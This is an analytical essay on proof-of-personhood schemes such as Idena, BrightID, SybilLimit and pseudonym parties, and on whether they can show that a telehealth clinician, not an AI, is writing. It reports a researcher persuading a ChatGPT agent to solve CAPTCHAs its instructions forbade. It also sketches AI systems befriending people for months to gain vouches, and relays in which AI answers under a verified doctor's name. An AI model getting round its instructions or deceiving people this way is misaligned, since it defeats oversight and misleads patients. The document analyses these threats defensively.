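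Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined by hand the public transactions of all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operator held the members' private keys, which a pool no longer needed. These signs included accounts that joined or closed within moments of each other, and accounts that handed over money they had earned before joining the pool. All 31 pools showed such signs, with minor exceptions. They counted pools that sent money to one another as having one operator, which left 23 separate operators.

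In May 2022 these 23 entities made up less than 0.6% of the independent parties on the network but controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them, one Russian, one Indonesian and one of unknown origin, held about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The share of accounts that people ran on their own had fallen from 62% to 27% in less than a year.

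### Two dollars a round

Each account earned roughly $2 to $14 per ceremony, for about half an hour of a person's time. The operator received the money and decided how much to pass on to that person.

Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. The Indonesian operator ran more than 1,400 accounts. If each person received the median wage for half an hour, or $0.36, the operator would have kept $1.64 to $13.64 per account, or about $2,300 to $19,000 per ceremony, before other costs.

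Some people may not have been paid. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking the test, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the children received money or thought it was a game. At least one person apparently escaped an operator's control. The operator publicly complained of a theft, but the transactions suggested that the account's verified holder had obtained the key, closed the account and taken the savings and the pool's rewards.

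### Puppeteers and accountable agents

Ohlhaver and colleagues call such an operator a puppeteer. They distinguish filtering out bots, which they call *de jure* Sybil resistance, from filtering out humans who act like bots, which they call *de facto* Sybil resistance. Idena's tests were designed to filter out bots, so a person who solves six puzzles on request and leaves every other decision to a puppeteer passes them easily.

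People can hand over their accounts without being exploited. Running the software is a nuisance, so a family may let one member look after everyone's accounts. The researchers would call that relative an accountable agent, who keeps the others informed and acts in their interest, and whom they can challenge if something goes wrong. A puppeteer also holds the keys but answers to nobody, and the people who take the tests either don't know there is a key or don't understand what it is for.

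The transactions can look identical in both cases, so the researchers had to infer which kind of operator was involved. They found no advertisements for key-keeping services, no lawsuits and no complaints from unpaid customers. It would be strange to find none of these if thousands of people had knowingly trusted strangers with their money. This argument is reasonable but indirect, so the 40% figure is more reliable as a measure of who controlled the accounts than of how many people were unaware of the arrangement. The true share of puppet accounts could also be higher, since the researchers did not examine 84 smaller pools that held another 21.5% of the accounts.

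Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. The findings about puppeteers embarrass Idena, so the two had little reason to exaggerate them. I would be more careful with their statement that the puzzles kept bots out during the period, because it reflects well on Nikulin's design. Payment records can't show whether a person or a program solved a flip. The operators' messages about paying people are better evidence that humans did most of the work.

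For a patient, it makes little difference whether the operator is a puppeteer or an accountable agent. Even if a doctor knowingly let an honest company run her account and was well paid for it, the patient would still be talking to somebody or something else, so holder binding fails in both cases. Idena's test provides evidence of humanity and, for the most part, uniqueness, and renews both every few weeks. It establishes presence for two minutes at a time and provides no evidence of licence or authorship.

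### Paying people for their savings instead

Because each pool had only one vote, people with their own accounts still held about 89% of the votes in May 2022, and they used those votes to change the rules. In March 2022, *IIP-4*, signed by midenaio, had proposed rewarding members according to their locked savings raised to the power of 0.9, so someone with ten times the savings would earn about eight times the reward. *IIP-5* extended this formula to the payments for keeping the network running, partly to reduce the income of pools that added nothing to their accounts' savings.

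This hurt puppeteers because they usually cashed out as soon as they could. The network of unknown origin eventually died out after the second change, and the Indonesian pool died out after later ones. But Idena had to give up paying every person an equal reward, which it had been founded to do.

### From distorted letters to photographs of motorcycles

Flips are a kind of CAPTCHA. Luis von Ahn and colleagues set out the theory behind CAPTCHAs in 2003. The designer chooses a problem that people find easy and AI can't yet solve, so the test works until somebody makes progress on that problem.

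People solved early CAPTCHAs by reading distorted letters, and later ones by picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. Both relied on weaknesses in machine vision that researchers were working hard to fix. In 2024 Plesner, Wattenhofer and a colleague reported that a program could solve Google's reCAPTCHAv2 image puzzles every time. United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI* notes that the program, which used an image-recognition model called YOLOv8, outperformed people.

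General-purpose AI systems have also learned to do this. IT Brew's *As AI solves CAPTCHAs, what's next* (2025) describes how Dorian Schultz, a researcher at the security company SPLX, persuaded a ChatGPT agent to complete several CAPTCHAs that its instructions told it not to solve. In September 2025, the agent still needed help with sliding a puzzle piece into place and reading some distorted text. An attacker can also train a program for one type of puzzle. Wu, Xue and colleagues did so for many types, starting from the same vision-language model each time, to compare how hard the puzzles are to break.

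Some IT professionals told IT Brew they expect websites to rely more on invisible checks, which assess visitors without setting a puzzle. These checks may help a website keep out bots, but they produce nothing a patient can see.

### How well software solves flips

Idena's designers thought flips would last longer because solving them requires common sense as well as recognition. The *FAQ* cites the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and argues that more data doesn't help a machine solve such problems. That example is now outdated, as researchers published a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2023.

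In 2020 Siddarth and colleagues reported that people solved 95% of flips, compared with 60% to 76% for teams using AI. In 2025 Plesner and colleagues ran a much larger test on 11,674 flips from Idena's early years. They had one model describe each picture and another decide which order of descriptions made a story. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.2% with these descriptions and 69.6% with the pictures themselves. The best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 77.9%, and a combination of 15 models reached 85.2%, compared with 95.3% for people.

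These scores were already high enough for many fake accounts to pass. A newcomer is scored on only six timed flips and needs five right answers to reach the 75% pass mark. If *p* is the chance of solving one flip, the chance of solving at least five of six is *p*⁶ + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*). The table assumes that each flip counts for one point, that errors are independent and that the software is fast enough.

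| Who or what answers | Flips solved | Chance of at least five out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9% | 60% |
| 15 models combined | 85.2% | 78% |
| People | 95.3% | 97% |

Plesner and colleagues concluded that Idena's reliance on flips for security "might be flawed". The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they left out OpenAI's o1, a model built for reasoning, because of its cost and technical problems. Current models probably solve flips about as well as people do, though this is an inference from progress on other tests of vision and reasoning.

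The unclaimed prizes on Idena's *Flip challenge* page are poor evidence that flips are too hard for software. The page offers up to $55,000 for software that solves between 71% and 80% of flips, and lists "No winner" at every level. But the program must also be open source, run without an internet connection and keep up its accuracy over three ceremonies. Plesner and colleagues reached 80.1% accuracy with five open models.

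### Faster puzzles, more often

If software can solve a puzzle given enough time, a designer can try shortening the time limit. *Human Challenge Oracle*, a January 2026 proposal by three researchers at the University of Deusto in Spain, would give each account a new task at regular intervals and 5 to 30 seconds to respond. The tasks include matching a distorted picture, reading a random phrase aloud and following a moving target.

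The researchers tested 30 people and several AI models. People completed 85% to 100% of each type of task. The models completed 12% of the picture matches, 18% of the short reasoning problems, and almost none of the other tasks. The models did worse partly because they were slower. They took an average of 18 seconds to match a picture, compared with 6 seconds for people, so faster models would narrow the gap in scores.

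The near-zero scores for speech and moving targets are even less informative because the researchers used vision-language models through their standard interfaces, without adapting them to the tasks. An attacker would presumably add a voice generator and a program to control the mouse. The researchers don't name the models, so it is hard to judge how far the results apply to newer ones.

The references add little support. The researchers cite a 2019 paper for the claim that models do much worse under strict time limits, but judging by its title, that paper is about classifying images. Three other references are hard to trace, including the only one cited to show that AI struggles with short interactive reasoning. The case for timed tasks therefore depends mainly on the small experiment, which the researchers call illustrative.

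The paper also acknowledges that people can solve the tasks for someone else. Its main result is that a cheat with *m* people, each able to complete *τ* tasks in a given period, can keep at most *m* × *τ* accounts active in that period. Software raises this limit only slightly, as long as it nearly always fails the tasks.

Suppose a telehealth platform set one 15-second task, approximately, every five minutes in each consultation. One worker could complete at most 20 tasks in five minutes, so 50 workers could support up to 1,000 AI consultations at once. In practice they would support fewer, because some tasks would arrive at the same time. The total cost would rise in proportion to the number of consultations, as the researchers promise, but each consultation could cost as little as a twentieth of a worker's wages for that time.

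Tighter deadlines would make this harder for cheats, but also for honest clinicians. Having to follow a moving dot every few minutes would distract a doctor from her patient, and a doctor with a tremor or poor eyesight might fail the test. The researchers recommend alternatives for people with impairments, but an attacker could then choose whichever alternative was easiest for software to pass.

### A doctor paid to pass the check

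Like Idena's operators, a telehealth company could pay real people, even licensed doctors, to pass periodic checks while software answered the patients. This is an inference from Idena and the limits of timed tasks, not a report of an actual case.

Suppose the patient with the red eye asks the provider to prove that she is human. A doctor in an office appears on camera, reads out the random phrase and returns to her queue of other checks. The patient sees that the provider has passed, and software writes the next message. The doctor really would be human, licensed and present during the check, but she wouldn't be writing the messages. More frequent checks wouldn't fix this unless they left her so little time in between that she might as well answer the patient herself.

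The incentive is also harder to remove than on Idena, which could stop paying people simply for being human. A telehealth company has to pay its clinicians, and if software lets one doctor's name cover 20 consultations at once, the company saves most of the cost of the other 19 doctors.

Legal liability should make doctors more reluctant to rent out their accounts than Idena's members were. Pool operators on Idena faced no penalty when caught, and three of the known large pools were in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, where Ohlhaver and colleagues thought claims would be hard to enforce in court. Patients can report a licensed doctor by name to a board or a lawyer. Her licence works somewhat like Idena's locked savings, but it is worth far more, and a board can take it away if she lends it out. An Idena member could lend out an account for years without losing the savings as a penalty.

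How strongly this deters a doctor depends on her chance of getting caught. If lending her name would earn her an extra $40,000 a year and losing her licence would cost her $1 million in future income, the arrangement stops being worthwhile financially when the chance of discovery is above 4% a year. Someone else used Peggy Randolph's login for about two years before a patient noticed, and the discovery depended on the impostor's death. It could not have happened that way if software had been answering.

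Liability is also a weaker deterrent if the doctor uses an anonymous personhood credential and nobody can reveal her name after a complaint. The patient's licensing board may be unable to discipline a doctor abroad. And the threat of losing a licence can't deter an unlicensed person whom the company hires only to pass a humanity check.

Some doctors might not know what they had agreed to. A company could keep a doctor's login active after her shift and let software keep consulting under her name. She would be like the people on Idena who knew their key but not what the operator did with it, except that a harmed patient could try to hold her responsible. Doctors therefore have their own reason to demand a record of every consultation held in their name.

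## BrightID and vouching through social ties

Idena's members didn't have to know one another, so an operator could recruit hundreds of strangers. BrightID, a free app launched in 2019, instead relies on ties between people and requires no iris scan or identity document. This might appeal to a patient, since a real doctor has friends and colleagues who know she exists. But BrightID's designers, too, set out to stop people from opening several accounts.

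### Attack edges

Vouching schemes treat a social network as a graph, in which accounts are nodes and the ties between them are edges. An attacker can create a million false accounts and link them to each other with almost no effort. A tie between a false account and an honest person, which researchers call an attack edge, is harder to get because that person has to agree to it. False accounts can reach the honest part of the network only through attack edges, however many accounts the attacker creates.

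*SybilLimit* (2008), by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, uses random walks to exploit this bottleneck, as did their earlier protocol, SybilGuard. A random walk starts at one account, moves to a randomly chosen contact, then to one of that contact's contacts, and so on. If a network has *n* honest members and *g* attack edges, the probability that a walk of *l* steps from a random honest member crosses an attack edge is at most *gl*/*n*. With a million honest members, 50 attack edges and 20 steps, the probability is at most one in 1,000.

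Simplified, SybilLimit decides whether to accept a newcomer in four steps:

1. The newcomer sends out many short walks and registers a cryptographic key at the last tie each walk crosses.
2. The member doing the checking, the verifier, also sends out many walks.
3. The verifier looks for a tie where one of these walks and one of the newcomer's both ended, and checks that the newcomer's key is there.
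4. The verifier also counts the newcomers accepted through each tie, and refuses more if one tie's count gets far above the average.

Two honest members will usually find a match. If a walk can end in 10,000 places and each member sends out 200 walks, they can expect 200 × 200 / 10,000 = 4 matches, and the chance of at least one is about 98%.

False accounts have to share a limited number of walk endings, the places where keys are registered. In each round of walks, one attack edge gives the attacker at most one such place for each step in a walk. With 20 steps and 200 rounds, that is at most 4,000 places. A false account needs about 200 of them to be as likely to get a match as an honest newcomer, so one attack edge supports about 20 false accounts.

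The walks need roughly log *n* steps, so the number of false accounts per attack edge grows as log *n*. For a million members, log₂ *n* is about 20, so 50 attack edges would admit on the order of 1,000 false accounts. The formula leaves out constants, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. In a simulated network of a million members, Yu and colleagues found about ten false accounts per attack edge, or about 500 for 50 edges. SybilGuard had let in nearly 2,000 per edge.

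Any one of these false accounts could deceive a patient. The guarantee also doesn't cover a small share of honest members, usually those close to an attack edge. A patient whom an impostor has already befriended could easily be one of them.

### Whether real networks fit the theory

The calculation assumes that the network is "fast mixing", which means that where a short walk ends does not depend on where it started. If a network consists of close groups with few ties between them, walks get stuck inside a group, and honest people in different groups fail to find a match and reject each other.

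Yu and colleagues tested data from two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers in which co-authors count as connected. They concluded that 10 to 20 steps were enough. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim objected that Yu's team had first removed people with few contacts. When Mohaisen's team kept only people in DBLP with at least five contacts, the network shrank from 614,981 members to 145,497. A service that applied this rule would turn away about three quarters of the people who wanted to join.

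Mohaisen and colleagues found that, even by a fairly loose standard, walks needed about 100 to 400 steps to mix in DBLP, YouTube and Facebook, and 1,500 to 2,500 in LiveJournal. These figures are for the worst starting points. Walks from most members mixed faster, though usually still more slowly than SybilLimit had assumed. Longer walks also help the attacker, because the number of false accounts admitted is the number of steps times the number of attack edges, so 50 attack edges would admit 5,000 false accounts at 100 steps.

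Random walks mixed most slowly on networks based on meeting in person. Dell'Amico and Roudier (2009), in *A Measurement of Mixing Time in Social Networks*, compared four networks, including that of OpenPGP, an encryption system whose users certify each other's keys after meeting. Walks mixed within about 20 steps on Epinions, a consumer review website, but far more slowly on OpenPGP. Dell'Amico and Roudier attribute this to people seldom meeting anyone from another country. Asking members to vouch only for people they know well therefore keeps attackers out, but it also leaves a greater number of honest people without anyone's trust.

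The theory may also be wrong about how attackers behave. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined false accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and found that most had no ties to other false accounts. The rest formed 7,094 separate clusters, 98% of which had fewer than ten members. Ford calls the single large region of false accounts a "movie-plot threat", because a real attacker can simply connect each false account to honest people.

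### A video call with a host

Two people connect on BrightID when one scans a code on the other's phone and both confirm the connection. Their names and photos stay on their phones, and BrightID's servers store the connection without names.

BrightID first ran an algorithm over this graph that was related to SybilLimit's random walks. According to BrightID's *Sybil Detection Updates*, it added a simpler rule when an app that gave away cryptocurrency began to grow quickly. A newcomer now only had to connect to a member of a "seed group", a group that BrightID trusted in advance, and could do so at an online "verification party". BrightID's *Receive Verifications* lists three kinds of verification:

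| Verification | What the person needs | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Meets | A video meeting with a host | The host |
| Bitu | Ties to friends and family who are already verified | A points system |
| Aura | A tie to at least one Aura evaluator | Evaluators, whom other participants oversee |

Most apps that use BrightID ask for Meets. Human Passport's *BrightID Stamp (Retired)* explains that people had to show themselves clearly on video, listen carefully and respond. So most apps have relied on a host's impression of a person on video, without the mathematical guarantee that random walks were supposed to provide.

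Bitu comes closer to vouching. BrightID's *Bitu Verification* says that people gain a point for each verified friend or relative whom they mark as "already known". They lose five points if someone they marked this way reports them, and one if a friend is penalised. A nurse with four verified friends would have four points. If one of those friends were penalised, she would drop to three, and an app that required four would no longer accept her, even though she had done nothing wrong.

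BrightID says in *Fighting small-scale sybil attacks with known identifiers* that its parties have worked against large attacks but smaller ones remain a problem. In a "split-personality" attack, one person opens several accounts and gets each verified by a different circle of friends. BrightID's designer also reported seeing people sell their accounts because they didn't know what the accounts were, in a reply to a July 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

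Someone who sells a BrightID account can later take it back by asking trusted contacts to help replace its key. Like Idena's locked savings, this discourages people from buying accounts but not from renting them.

BrightID remains small. Gitcoin's *BrightID Universal Proof of Uniqueness* (2024), a funding application, claimed more than 78,000 verified users, and BrightID's home page lists 15 apps. Human Passport, which scores how likely an account is to belong to a unique person, stopped counting BrightID in January 2026. BrightID's documentation describes Aura as under development, though Aura's website already invites people to get verified.

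### Proof of Humanity's public videos

Proof of Humanity relies on public scrutiny instead of a private call. In the plan Siddarth and colleagues described in 2020, an applicant submits a photo, a short biography and a video, and an existing member vouches for the applicant and puts down a deposit. Anyone who thinks an entry is false or a duplicate can challenge it. An online court run by Kleros, the project behind the register, decides the dispute. If the challenge succeeds, the challenger can collect the deposit, and the member who vouched is removed from the register.

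The deposits give strangers a reason to look for fakes and members a reason to be careful. Members are encouraged to vouch only for people they have met physically, but a deposit can't prove that a meeting took place.

Attackers can target a register's rules instead of its entries, as happened with HumanityDAO, an earlier register. Its members voted on applicants' social media profiles and had approved about 640 people. According to Siddarth and colleagues, one of several attacks changed the register's software so that joining became prohibitively expensive. The project closed in January 2020.

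Proof of Humanity was in use by July 2023, when Buterin wrote that signing up "means publishing your face on the internet". This carries an extra risk for doctors. Whoever faked David Taylor-Robinson's advertisements needed only conference footage, and a public video of a doctor speaking to the camera would presumably also be enough.

### When the new friend is an AI

In 2020 Ford warned that software might soon produce talking heads convincing enough to pass online verification. Live avatars aren't that convincing yet, judging by how quickly people said they noticed them in the calls that Barrington and colleagues recorded. A BrightID host, who is looking for fakes, should spot them at least as quickly, but the avatars are likely to improve.

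A person using a face swap may already be a greater threat to a video meeting than a conversational AI. BrightID holds its parties at different times, so one person can attend several and open an account at each. A host might recognise someone who came back the next week, but not if that person used a different face. The attacker would not need conversational AI because they could answer the host's questions themselves.

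A Proof of Humanity video is easier to fake than a call because the applicant can record it as many times as necessary and nobody can interrupt with a question. If the fake is good enough, a challenger has no evidence to cite against it.

The time it takes to build a friendship limits software far less than it limits people, so vouching through friends is less safe than it seems. SybilLimit limits the number of false accounts accepted for each attack edge, which is a tie between an honest user and a false account, but it doesn't limit the number of attack edges. Yu and colleagues assumed that people would be slow to trust strangers. They estimated that an attacker would need almost 100,000 ties to honest people before false accounts outnumbered a million honest ones. No human con artist could keep up 100,000 friendships, but an AI system could plausibly write to that many people every day,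 remember their birthdays and ask about their children.

After six months, many of those people might sincerely mark their correspondent as "already known". Each false account could then have its own honest friends and no ties to other false accounts, so an algorithm would have no suspicious cluster to find. Under Bitu's rules, once somebody reported the false friend, the people it had deceived would lose points, and so would their own friends.

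This is an inference from how the schemes work. In the experiments that come closest to testing it, such as the HeartBot trial, conversations lasted only minutes. Six months would give an AI more chances to make a mistake, but also more time to befriend someone. A simple defence is to count only ties between people who have met in person, though Dell'Amico and Roudier found that networks of such ties mix slowest.

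### One body in one place

Ford's preferred answer is the pseudonym party, an event like the one Borge and colleagues proposed. Everyone enters before the doors close and leaves with one token. At a small event, an organiser scans a code from each person's phone and sends everyone the list. If 40 people are in the room and the list has 41 codes, anyone can count heads and object. The tokens expire at the next party, so people have to keep attending.

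If the parties are held in many towns, they must all close their doors at the same moment, so that someone in a hall in Lyon can't also be in one in Geneva. The test requires a physical body, so software can't pass it however intelligent it becomes. Ford expects this to hold until there are convincing humanoid robots.

Dishonest organisers could still invent a party and publish AI-generated footage of the crowd. Ford therefore suggests a secret lottery that sends regular attendees from one town to watch the party in another. The organisers wouldn't know which strangers were witnesses, so they would have to bribe or threaten nearly everyone they didn't recognise.

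Encointer, a cryptocurrency project, assigns people to small meetings instead, also in person and at the same time everywhere. Its weakness is that one attacker may control a whole group and report a meeting that never happened. If an attacker controls 10% of the accounts and one of them is placed in a pair, the chance that the other account is also the attacker's is about 10%. In a group of four, the chance that all three others are is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Ford points out that an attacker can reinvest the profits in more accounts, so even a small advantage may grow.

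A party proves that someone attended in person and collected a token. That supports the claims that the owner was human at enrolment and has only one token until the next party. But the token is digital, so its owner can give it to an AI system afterwards.

Ford proposes a partial defense against bribery and threats. Each attendee goes alone into a booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fakes that look the same. The attendee gives a fake to the person applying the pressure and keeps the real one. This works for votes because the count can ignore the fakes without revealing which they were. But a patient checking a doctor's token would need an immediate answer, and a blackmailer could run the same check to see whether the token was real.

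Parties also exclude people who can't attend at a fixed time, including clinicians on a night shift. Ford suggests varying the hour, or letting people at work use location tracking and witnesses to prove they weren't at any party. A ward nurse could prove this fairly easily, but a therapist who works alone at home would have no witnesses.

### Depending on other people

Vouching avoids collecting biometrics, but it reveals who knows whom. BrightID's *Universal Proof of Uniqueness* (2020) describes a design in which every server holds a complete copy of the graph of connections, and anyone may run a server. The graph has no names, but Ford notes that the pattern of a person's ties is often distinctive enough to identify them. BrightID's designer accepts that someone could overlay other graphs on this one, and that an authority that seized a phone might treat its owner as "guilty by association".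 A psychiatrist who connected with her patients in such an app would create a record of who was in treatment.

Vouching also gives families and communities power over their members. In BrightID's 2020 design, each person needed a "primary group", such as close family, to become verified. More than half the group had to approve, and any member could veto. Two of a person's trusted contacts could also help replace the key to an account, so two controlling relatives in that role could take it over. BrightID did plan for some pressure by letting people secretly mark a connection so that it didn't count towards verification. This helps someone whom a relative pushes into vouching, but it doesn't help someone whose relatives refuse to vouch for her.

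Isolated people and newcomers have nobody to ask to vouch for them. BrightID's designer calls the need to know an existing member its "main challenge". Newcomers can meet a host at a Meets party without knowing anyone, but the designer regards these parties as a stop-gap. A refugee doctor who has just arrived in a new country might have 20 years of experience but no contacts in the network.

### A colleague's word and an employer's

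Ford argues that vouching works much better for some facts than for others. Friends can confirm that a woman plays the piano because they have heard her, but they can't confirm that she has no second identity online. This is a serious objection to using social ties to establish uniqueness. It matters much less to a patient, who wants to know that the clinician exists and can do the job. Colleagues who have seen a surgeon operate, for example, can vouch for both.

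Aura already advertises verification by friends, family and coworkers, for certifications as well as uniqueness. A hypothetical version for medicine might require a doctor to have her cryptographic key signed by three licensed colleagues who had worked with her in person. The patient's phone could then check the signatures. A licensing body would have to issue each colleague's key so that software couldn't invent the people vouching. No source describes a clinic that uses this design.

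An employer's confirmation rests on different evidence and gives the employer different reasons to be honest:

| Question | Colleagues | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| What do they know? | How she works, if they have worked beside her | Her identity documents, licence and login records |
| Can they tell who is using her account today? | Rarely | Sometimes, if the company monitors it |
| Why might they mislead the patient? | Friendship, or fear of losing her support in return | Software is cheaper than a doctor |
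| What happens if they are wrong? | Embarrassment, or discipline if a board treats it as misconduct | Lawsuits, fines and lost business |

Vouching by colleagues is most useful when the patient doesn't trust the platform. A company that invented a doctor could confirm her employment itself, but if colleagues had to vouch for her, it would need to persuade three real doctors to risk their reputations for someone who didn't exist. An employer is better placed than colleagues to notice misuse of a real doctor's account. Peggy Randolph's former colleagues, for example, could honestly have vouched for her while her wife was seeing the patients.

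Vouching could also give colleagues a new way to punish someone. A doctor who reported unsafe care at her hospital might find that nobody there would vouch for her. A licensing body would have to offer another way to verify doctors like her and those in solo practice.

Telehealth makes vouching less reliable, because clinicians who work from home may know each other only from video meetings. They could sincerely vouch for a colleague who was an avatar.

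## Verified people who hand the conversation to an AI

A colleague can truthfully vouch for a clinician without knowing where the clinician's words come from. In the cases below, a real person used their own account, but an AI system supplied some or all of their words.

### Therapists who consulted ChatGPT

In September 2025, Laurie Clarke reported in MIT Technology Review that Declan, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles, had discovered his therapist using ChatGPT during an online session. The connection was poor, so Declan suggested that they both turn off their cameras. The therapist then shared his screen by mistake, and Declan watched him type what Declan was saying into ChatGPT and pick out answers to use. Declan kept quiet about it, read the suggestions as they appeared and began offering them himself before the therapist could. When Declan later confronted him, the therapist cried and said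 he had felt they were getting nowhere.

Another client, Hope, messaged her therapist after her dog died and received a kind reply, but the software had left a line at the top introducing a "more human" version of the message. Hope felt betrayed, and she was in therapy partly because she had difficulty trusting people. Clarke became suspicious of an email from her own therapist because of its font and polish. In *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*, a Futurism summary of Clarke's reporting, Al-Sibai describes the secrecy as a major cause of the clients' distrust.

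All three found out because a therapist had been careless. A therapist who copied text more carefully would have left no such clues, so these cases can't show how common the practice is.

In Declan's session, every claim except authorship seems to have been true. His therapist was human, used his own account and was live on the call, and nothing in the report suggests that he lacked a licence. He could have passed a face check at any point in the session without cheating. The authorship claim was only partly false, since the therapist chose which suggestions to repeat. Declan also lost some privacy, because his therapist was sending Declan's words to another company.

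### Koko's 30,000 messages

Koko, a free peer-support service, tried something similar on a larger scale. On Koko, people post about a problem and other users reply. According to Gizmodo, Koko briefly let those helpers generate a reply with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT, which they could then send, edit or reject.

Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. In the copy of the thread on Upcarta, he wrote that the test covered about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, and that humans supervised the AI "as needed". Recipients rated the AI-composed messages significantly higher than messages that people wrote alone, and response times fell by half.

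Koko still ended the test after a few days. Morris told Gizmodo that it "felt kind of sterile". He also wrote that the benefits disappeared once people learned a machine had helped. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), a reposted news story, reports that he had no official data to share, so the ratings and the later disappointment both rest on his account.

That account is also hard to reconcile with Morris's defence against his critics. He told Gizmodo Australia that Koko had explained the AI's role when users signed up, and that each message carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Either recipients understood this and knew about the AI when they gave the high ratings, or they learned about it only later and the notice had failed to inform them.

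New Scientist had to update *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) after Morris clarified how the test worked, because his first posts had led many readers to think that people had unknowingly chatted with a bot. That impression was unfair to Koko, since a human helper stood between the software and the recipient. But the clarification doesn't answer the critics' second complaint. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* argues that people seeking support had never properly agreed to take part in an experiment. A short notice on a reply arrives after someone has asked for help, and it doesn't explain how much of the reply came from software.

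### Drafts in the doctor's inbox

Hospitals now give doctors much the same tool. When a patient writes through an online portal, software connected to the medical record drafts a reply, and the doctor can edit it, send it or start again.

So far, clinicians have made little use of these drafts. At a large health system in New York City, 75 professionals used 19.4% of them between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). In a Dutch study of 919 messages, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but only 227 of the messages they sent, about a quarter, contained more than a tenth of the draft's text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found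 that use was low in real clinics and that nearly every draft needed edits.

AI drafting tools don't reliably save doctors time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* summarises a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer messages. They tended to keep the AI's pleasantries and rewrite the medical content. The part of a message most likely to come from the AI was therefore the warm opening, which a patient might take as a sign of a human author.

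In July 2026, Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* reported on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The AI drafts often missed the clinical context, and Sarah Preum of Dartmouth said that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one."

Doctors may edit AI drafts less as the drafts improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians to rate drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, averaged 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models, averaged 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians expected to edit them much less. The study did not measure actual editing time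 or safety, but it suggests that the low usage figures from 2023 and 2024 may soon be out of date.

### Whether the reviewer catches the mistakes

A draft that needs little editing also gives a busy doctor less reason to read closely. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) predicted that obvious flaws would put clinicians off a draft while subtler ones slipped through, and found that subtle errors of clinical reasoning were relatively more common in the drafts that clinicians used. These errors included failing to send a patient for more urgent care and leaving out what to do if symptoms got worse. Such omissions are hard to catch because the doctor has to notice that something is missing.

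In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, twenty primary care doctors answered patient messages using AI drafts, some of which contained deliberate errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient could be harmed.

The result fits a wider pattern called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

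### How a relay works

Declan's therapist did most of his own talking. In a relay, a verified person passes the check and an AI system supplies the whole conversation:

1. A real clinician enrols, and the platform confirms her identity and licence.
2. When a consultation starts, she proves who she is with her face, card or phone.
3. The verifier accepts the proof and the patient sees a tick or badge.
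4. The patient's questions go to an AI system, which composes the answers.
5. The answers reach the patient under her name. In a chat, software can send them directly. On video, she can read them aloud.
6. If another check arrives, she answers it, and the AI carries on.

Stronger proof of a doctor's identity doesn't show whether she wrote her own messages. Suppose she thinks about a patient's red eye and types, "Take out your contact lenses and come in tomorrow." In another consultation, an AI system writes the same sentence and she copies it. Her face, key, licence and message are the same in both cases, so the patient's phone receives the same data. Any check of that data that accepts the first consultation must also accept the second.

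Let *p* stand for everything proved about the person and *m* for the message. A verifier accepts or rejects a consultation by computing a function *V*(*p*, *m*). If two consultations have the same *p* and the same *m*, *V* gives the same answer for both, even if the doctor wrote *m* in one and an AI wrote it in the other. A perfect iris match, an unforgeable signature or an up-to-date licence check makes *p* more certain but doesn't show who wrote *m*.

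To overcome this, a verifier would need further evidence, such as signs of AI in the wording, which human readers often miss, or a record of how the message was written.

World Foundation, which oversees World ID, described the limits of such proofs in an August 2026 letter to American financial regulators about identity checks for stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency). The letter, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), distinguishes between human presence, human continuity (whether this is the same person as at an earlier event) and control of a credential. It lists relay and "session handoff" among the threats that a check should address.

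The letter also mentions proof that a human has approved a particular action. None of these forms of assurance shows who composed a message. Approval is enough for a payment, because a bank mainly needs to know that the customer agreed to it, but a patient may also want to know whether the advice a doctor approved was the doctor's own judgement or an AI's.

### Possible answers

Repeated presence checks, such as a new Deep Face selfie every ten minutes, would stop a doctor from starting a session and leaving. But Declan's therapist never left, and a doctor who stays can read an AI's replies from a second screen the whole time.

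A platform could instead control the device by giving clinicians a laptop that runs only approved programs, blocks pasting and records the screen, much as some universities do for online exams. This would have exposed Declan's therapist, and it would stop the simplest kind of relay. But it wouldn't detect an earpiece or a phone lying next to the keyboard. Recording the screen also creates another copy of the patient's private conversations. And if the platform itself is running the AI, its control of the device doesn't protect the patient.

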